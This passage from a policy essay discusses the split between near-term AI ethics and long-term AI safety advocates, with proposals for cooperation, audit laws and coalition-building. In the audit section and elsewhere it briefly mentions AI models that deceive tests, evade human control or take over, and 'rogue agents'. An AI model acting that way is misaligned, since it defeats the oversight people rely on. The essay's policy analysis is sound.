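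The charge of capture fits some of these cases better than others. Three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if the bill was designed to protect them from competitors. SB 53 is less clear, since Anthropic endorsed it after the legislature had removed the provisions that companies disliked most. Anthropic's leaked bill fits the charge best, because a company had drafted national rules for its own industry, with a high bar for government action and a clause against stricter state laws. Both camps worry about capture, since many safety advocates signed the declaration, which contains a principle headed "No Regulatory Capture".

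Opponents can also divide a coalition by giving one member what it wants. The first part of the White House's framework is about protecting children, the cause that helped defeat preemption in 2025. If child-safety groups dropped their objections in return for these protections, the other allies would lose their most popular partner. Companies have tried something similar with money. Transformer reports that some child-safety groups left a coalition called Parents & Kids Safe AI when they realised OpenAI was funding it.

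### Build it carefully, or not at all?

Many recent arguments have been within the long-term camp. Tegmark divides it into people who want to reach superintelligence safely and people who don't want anyone to race towards it. The first group thinks competition between companies or with China means somebody will build it, so the builder should be a developer who takes the danger seriously. The second thinks nobody knows how to control such a system, and that even a careful developer would fail.

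In 2023 both groups could sign the extinction statement, and several heads of AI companies did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, in nearly the same terms the declaration later used. The 2025 statement was partly meant to bring the disagreement into the open. Tegmark says he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign it and none did.

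People who favour building superintelligence carefully object to a ban for several reasons. There is no agreed definition of superintelligence, so a law could cover ordinary research or nothing at all. A ban might also drive development into secret programmes whose safety outsiders could not check. Some support a global agreement to slow down, but think a relatively responsible company should not stop alone while others continue. Their opponents answer that most industries must prove a product safe before selling it, and that every company can use the argument against stopping alone to justify continuing.

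Some campaigners have looked for a demand that both groups can accept. Michael Trazzi's hunger strike outside Google DeepMind asked the company to stop releasing models if all its competitors agreed to do the same. Four months later a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause on those terms, and he replied "I think so". In March 2026 Trazzi's San Francisco protest for a similar conditional pause drew about 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier American safety protests. The executives' call for a slowdown that September narrowed the gap further. However, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as wanting a permanent ban as well as a pause, and no leading developer has asked for a permanent ban.

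For laws about the most powerful models, this division now matters more than the old one. The side safety advocates take determines whether they ask Congress for a ban or for reporting rules and tests. A bill that satisfies one side can look like a betrayal to the other, as Anthropic's draft did. People from both of the old camps can also take the same side, as the similar demands of Émile Torres and Eliezer Yudkowsky show.

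Some progressives already choose their allies this way. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to pausing it. He objected to the groups' relations with AI companies, not to their fear of extinction, which Sanders shares. Organisations that want no superintelligence at all can answer that objection more easily, because they have less to lose by offending Anthropic or OpenAI.

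The old division still matters more for most other legislation. Neither wing of the long-term camp put much effort into AB 2930 or SB 7, and a ban on superintelligence would not have changed how employers may use software to hire and fire people. The old division also determines who will share a platform. Bender and Hanna ridiculed Tegmark more than any other panellist, though he opposes building superintelligence as firmly as anyone in the long-term camp.

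## Can the two sides cooperate without agreeing?

People have been proposing ways to end the conflict between the two camps since at least 2018. The main proposals would all let each camp keep its own view of the risks, but they differ in how much else people would have to give up.

### The terms on offer

Some proposals for cooperation would take up researchers' time but require no other sacrifice. In a short 2019 article, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, called the division a mistake and urged more attention to the connections between near-term and long-term problems. For example, if nobody can explain a model's decisions, that is a problem for a defendant today and would be a worse one for anyone trying to control a far more capable system. Price also wants a "joined-up approach" to both kinds of risk, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation.

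In a 2018 paper, Baum proposed replacing the division between near-term and long-term advocates with one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Most people worried about either present or future AI would be societalists. He rewrote Kate Crawford's complaint that superintelligence is a distraction, naming pride in technical achievement as the distraction instead. He suggested three joint activities that he thought would need no compromise: making it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, doing technical research that helps with both present and future systems, and improving policy. His example of the technical research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which people in both factions had praised, according to its co-author Dario Amodei.

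Policy turned out to need more compromise than Baum expected. He recommended fellowships to bring AI experts into government, but by 2023 critics were attacking the Horizon Institute's fellows because it mattered which experts entered government. His new dividing line has also become less useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic both say they build AI for the benefit of humanity and so would count as societalists along with most of their critics.

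Bristow and colleagues reject the idea of two camps and offer five ways to weaken it. Governments can make different departments responsible for different risks. In some cases, the public can help decide how companies develop AI. Researchers can work in mixed groups, test disputed claims and say publicly when the other side is right. People who unexpectedly agree with the other side are "surprising validators", and Arvind Narayanan was one when he admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument.

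Before they cooperate, some near-term advocates want the long-term camp to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, and so helps them to do harm, even if the risk is real. A safety researcher could admit this and still think the danger just as great, although opponents would probably quote the admission against the next safety bill. Bristow and colleagues also suggest a step for the critics, based on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept, such as justice, and particular conceptions of it. Someone who rejects the TESCREAL ideologies could still accept the concept of AI safety and help to develop a better conception of it.

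By spring 2023 some people in the long-term camp wanted a political coalition against the AI companies. They reasoned that a handful of companies decide what to build while everyone else bears the risk, whether the product is a stupid machine that institutions trust too much or the beginning of superintelligence. Both camps could therefore support limits on computing power, copyright suits, competition law and liability for harm. But they might still disagree about how far to go. Someone who expects extinction has reason to stop the research altogether, whereas someone who sees a useful technology with some unjust uses may only want to end those uses.

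Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two camps try to agree on particular policies without settling whose reasons for them are right. They take this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls it an incompletely theorised agreement. In one of Sunstein's examples, people who value nature for its own sake and people who hope an obscure plant might yield a medicine can vote for the same law to protect endangered species. Stix and Maas also cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example, since its supporters had very different philosophies.

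They recommend these agreements when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They suggest four subjects: the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and the use of AI to monitor and steer citizens. Near-term advocates object to present-day surveillance and manipulation, while longtermists also fear that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones.

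| Proposal | What the camps would share | What the near-term camp gives up | What the long-term camp gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Research problems | Some time | Some time |
| Baum | A campaign for AI that benefits society | The claim that worry about the future is a distraction | The habit of treating present harms as trivial |
| Bristow and colleagues | Institutions, projects and tests of disputed claims | Wholesale rejection of AI safety | Silence about who profits from talk of extinction |
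| Coalition against the companies | An opponent | Mockery of people who fear extinction | Friendly relations with AI companies |
| Stix and Maas | Particular policies | The demand that allies share its reasons | The same |

Stix and Maas support their case with three historical cases. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to involve politicians in the responsible development of their field. Three selected cases can't establish that unity caused the successes. The biologists at Asilomar were also mostly setting rules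 for their own work, which is easier than getting rival advocates to agree on rules for an industry that opposes them.

### Drafting an audit law

Compulsory outside audits are a good test of this method, because people in both camps want them. A near-term advocate could give these reasons:

- outsiders, and not the companies, published the error rates in *Gender Shades*;
- Timnit Gebru's departure from Google suggests that employees who criticise a product may not keep their jobs;
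- people whom a system has harmed need evidence to take to court.

A long-term advocate could give quite different ones:

- competition gives developers a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities;
- a deceptive model might pass routine tests, so specialists need to design harder ones;
- a government can't decide when to stop a project if it doesn't know what the model can do.

Both sides could vote for a clause requiring an independent auditor whom the company cannot choose or dismiss, even if neither side accepted any of the other's reasons for it.

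The two sides would probably disagree over the next clause, which has to say which systems the law covers. Long-term advocates would define them by computing power, as California's two safety bills did. A hiring filter or a face recognition program needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power set as the bills' threshold, so the law would miss most of what the near-term camp wants audited. Near-term advocates would define them by use, such as hiring, policing and welfare decisions. That definition would miss a very powerful model that a company was still using only inside its own laboratory.

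| Clause | Near-term draft | Long-term draft | Could one law contain both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Independent of the company | Independent of the company | Yes, in the same words |
| Systems covered | Those that make important decisions about people | Those trained with the most computing power | Yes, in separate parts |
| Tests | Error rates for different groups, studies of people affected | Help with weapons, deception, evasion of human control | Yes, with two sets of auditors and higher costs |
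| Publication | Full results, so that people can challenge them | Some results secret, in case they help attackers | Only with exceptions that both sides would dispute |
| After a failed audit | Withdrawal and compensation | No release, and perhaps no further training | Yes |

A law with one half for each camp would be a bargain in which each supports the other's half in return for its own. It would no longer be an incompletely theorised agreement, because each camp would be supporting clauses it had no reason of its own to want. The bargain would also be easy to break, because a government could delay one half and keep the other. The EU's AI Act similarly has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses but not those for powerful models. If a government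 did the same to an audit law, the long-term camp would have to decide whether to fight for the half it didn't need.

Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements can be brittle, since people who never discussed their differences won't know where the agreement ends. They also warn that agreeing on one policy too early could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. But they think the worst result would be agreement on a vague principle. A statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" commits a company to nothing, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. An audit law would have the same flaw if its drafters avoided the dispute over coverage by requiring audits of "dangerous AI" without defining the term.

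### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

The bargain would be more stable if the long-term camp had its own reason to care about present harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers one by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, causes an existential catastrophe. An accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already described ways existing kinds of AI might affect other sources of existential risk.

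Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has discouraged dissent. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Cyberattacks using AI then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust one another or their governments enough to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

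The two risks call for different precautions, but a government could take both. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would watch particular sectors and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, pointing to COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. Those connections could spread a collapse further than earlier ones, but they don't explain why recovery would be impossible, and most economies recovered from the pandemic fairly quickly.

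Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring could reveal early warning signs, but acknowledges that researchers still lack good ways to identify dangerous thresholds or calculate the combined risk. Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it reflects how little anyone knows, and a stronger claim would need support from the kind of simulations Kasirzadeh proposes.

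The scenario also relies on some dangers that the long-term camp already fears, including AI-designed pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. It is less clear whether discrimination or wrongful arrests would add much to the chance of collapse, and Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. Near-term advocates may therefore dislike the argument, since they think a wrongful arrest matters whether or not it weakens civilisation.

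The idea has still attracted people who reject the usual warnings. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite it when they discuss how chatbots reduce traffic to news sites and so speed up the decline of journalism. People who disagree completely about superintelligence could study this kind of decline together.

### Shared goals and shared identities

The most famous evidence that shared goals can reconcile rivals comes from a 1954 experiment at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys, aged about 11, into two groups, kept them apart for about a week, and then had them compete for prizes. The groups soon traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

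Bringing the boys together for meals and films did not help, and some of the meals ended in food fights. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. Sherif called these superordinate goals. After several of these joint tasks, the boys became much friendlier. In each group, about 7% of the friends the boys named before the tasks were from the other group. Afterwards, the figure was 36% in one group and 23% in the other.

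Sherif's study was very small and had no comparison group. The adults also controlled everything, and the psychologist Michael Billig pointed out that they were a third group with power over the other two. Gina Perry, who studied Sherif's records, reported that the staff had encouraged the hostility. She also described an earlier attempt in 1953, in which the boys made friends before the researchers separated them. Those boys never became real enemies, and began to suspect the adults instead.

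A British study supports the same conclusion. In 1983 Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer reported on scouts who already knew each other well. Competing at their annual camp produced little of the hostility that Sherif had described. If this applies to adults, AI researchers who meet regularly should be able to compete for grants without becoming hostile to each other.

Cooperation can also backfire. When Stephen Worchel and colleagues had laboratory groups compete and then work together, the groups liked each other more if the joint work succeeded but less if it failed. The AI camps therefore have reason to begin with campaigns they can win. Their shared opposition to federal preemption in 2025 was a good choice by that standard, but a long, unsuccessful campaign to ban superintelligence could leave each side blaming the other.

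Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that people become less biased when they start to see two groups as one. In their 1989 experiment with colleagues, members of two small groups who came to see themselves as one showed less bias, mainly because they thought better of the former outsiders. But the larger group can also feel like a threat. In a 2000 study by Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg, Australian humanities and science students showed more bias when the researchers emphasised only their shared university than when they emphasised both the university and the students' own fields.

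Hornsey and Hogg's result fits Marilynn Brewer's theory that people want both to belong and to be distinct. A further problem, identified by Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel, is that members of each subgroup tend to treat their own group as the model for the larger one. If both AI camps joined a movement called "AI safety", the long-term camp might assume it set the standard. A joint campaign that let both keep their names would probably work better.

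None of these experiments involved a disagreement as deep as the one about AI. The boys at Robbers Cave had no beliefs to defend, and they had little left to fight about when the tournament ended. Shared goals may make the two sides of the AI debate more polite, but they can't settle whether legislators should regulate models by size or by use.

### Objections to broad coalitions

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues for a much broader alliance. It cites a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, and suggests that the issue may need to join other causes to reach the agenda at all. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, wants to take "side roads" through worries about children and data centres. Anton Leicht, by contrast, fears that a popular movement would become an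 "omnicause" whose members would drop existential risk when it was time to write a law.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass something anyway and organised groups will shape it. He is probably right that staying out is also risky. But Leicht's fear is reasonable, and near-term advocates have as much reason to share it, because the main text of the Pro-Human AI Declaration leaves out discrimination.

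Some safety advocates object more specifically that only politicians who understand the danger will accept the drastic measures they want, such as strict limits on private ownership of advanced chips and an agreement with China to pause development. People who dislike data centres because of electricity bills won't necessarily defend such measures. This objection is strongest for an international pause and much weaker for audits or whistleblower protection, which people can support without thinking about superintelligence.

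A broad movement also has less control over its message. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. Coalition partners may also become too careful. A safety group might stop publishing its estimates of extinction because its allies find them absurd, and an ethics group might hesitate to investigate a company that had helped its partners.

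Companies and governments can use one side's concerns as cover for neglecting the other's. Near-term advocates have complained about this for years, and some long-term advocates now say something similar. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that institutions make token gestures about trust or narrow risks while sidelining catastrophic ones. It doubts that gradual coalition-building will be enough and recommends preparing for a sudden change in public opinion, most plausibly after an AI disaster. Even then, legislators would probably turn first to people they already trusted, so campaigners would still need allies beforehand.

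Narayanan and Kapoor object to making extinction the centre of a safety movement because they think warnings of extinction are wrong and harm AI safety. But they agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes. Since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations for the next pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1–2 per person per year in most countries.

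They think AI mostly amplifies weaknesses like these. They therefore object to treating AI-assisted bioweapons as a problem for alignment researchers, and would rather strengthen society's defences. They also question whether more urgent public warnings lead to better policy.

The pandemic example supports their doubts about warnings, since sober, well-founded ones achieved so little. It is also a problem for their own approach, because voters and politicians have shown little interest in paying for resilience. Fear of extinction at least gets attention, though the immediate result in September 2026 was a set of voluntary standards. Stronger defences also would not settle what to do about systems like OpenAI's rogue agents. But both camps could support better public health and computer security for their own reasons, so resilience suits the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas describe.

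Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* proposes a compromise in which AI safety would be treated as the newest branch of systems safety, the engineering discipline that deals with accidents in complex systems. Interdisciplinary "safety science courts" would audit models, replicate claims and publish advice, much as drug-safety committees do. Extinction would remain a legitimate research topic, but would no longer be the only or most urgent reason for regulating AI. Engineers and social scientists could easily join such a field, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years would have to give up their top priority.

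### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the most direct attempt to give the camps a shared institution. Led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the governments' summit there, and met in Paris again a year later. Its name includes both camps' words, which is in line with the results of Hornsey and Hogg's experiment. It also gives long-term researchers a place to present work to people outside their own forums.

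The association's clearest achievement so far is that it exists and keeps meeting. Its first conference had little visible effect on the Paris summit, which concentrated on investment. The feud has also continued, with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna ridiculing Bernie Sanders's panel on extinction a few months after the second conference. The people who attend were presumably already willing to talk, though it would be unfair to expect a young academic association to win over its harshest critics.

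Russell signed the pause letter, so some near-term researchers may also regard the association as the other camp's project. The association could address that suspicion by sharing control of its programme and leadership with them, which would be a bigger concession from the long-term camp than putting "ethical" in the name.

Eating in the same room did not make the boys at Robbers Cave friends. The association would have a better chance of changing relations if it gave members a joint task, such as writing an audit standard that included both camps' tests. It could then check whether people who met there went on to write papers together, which attendance figures don't show.
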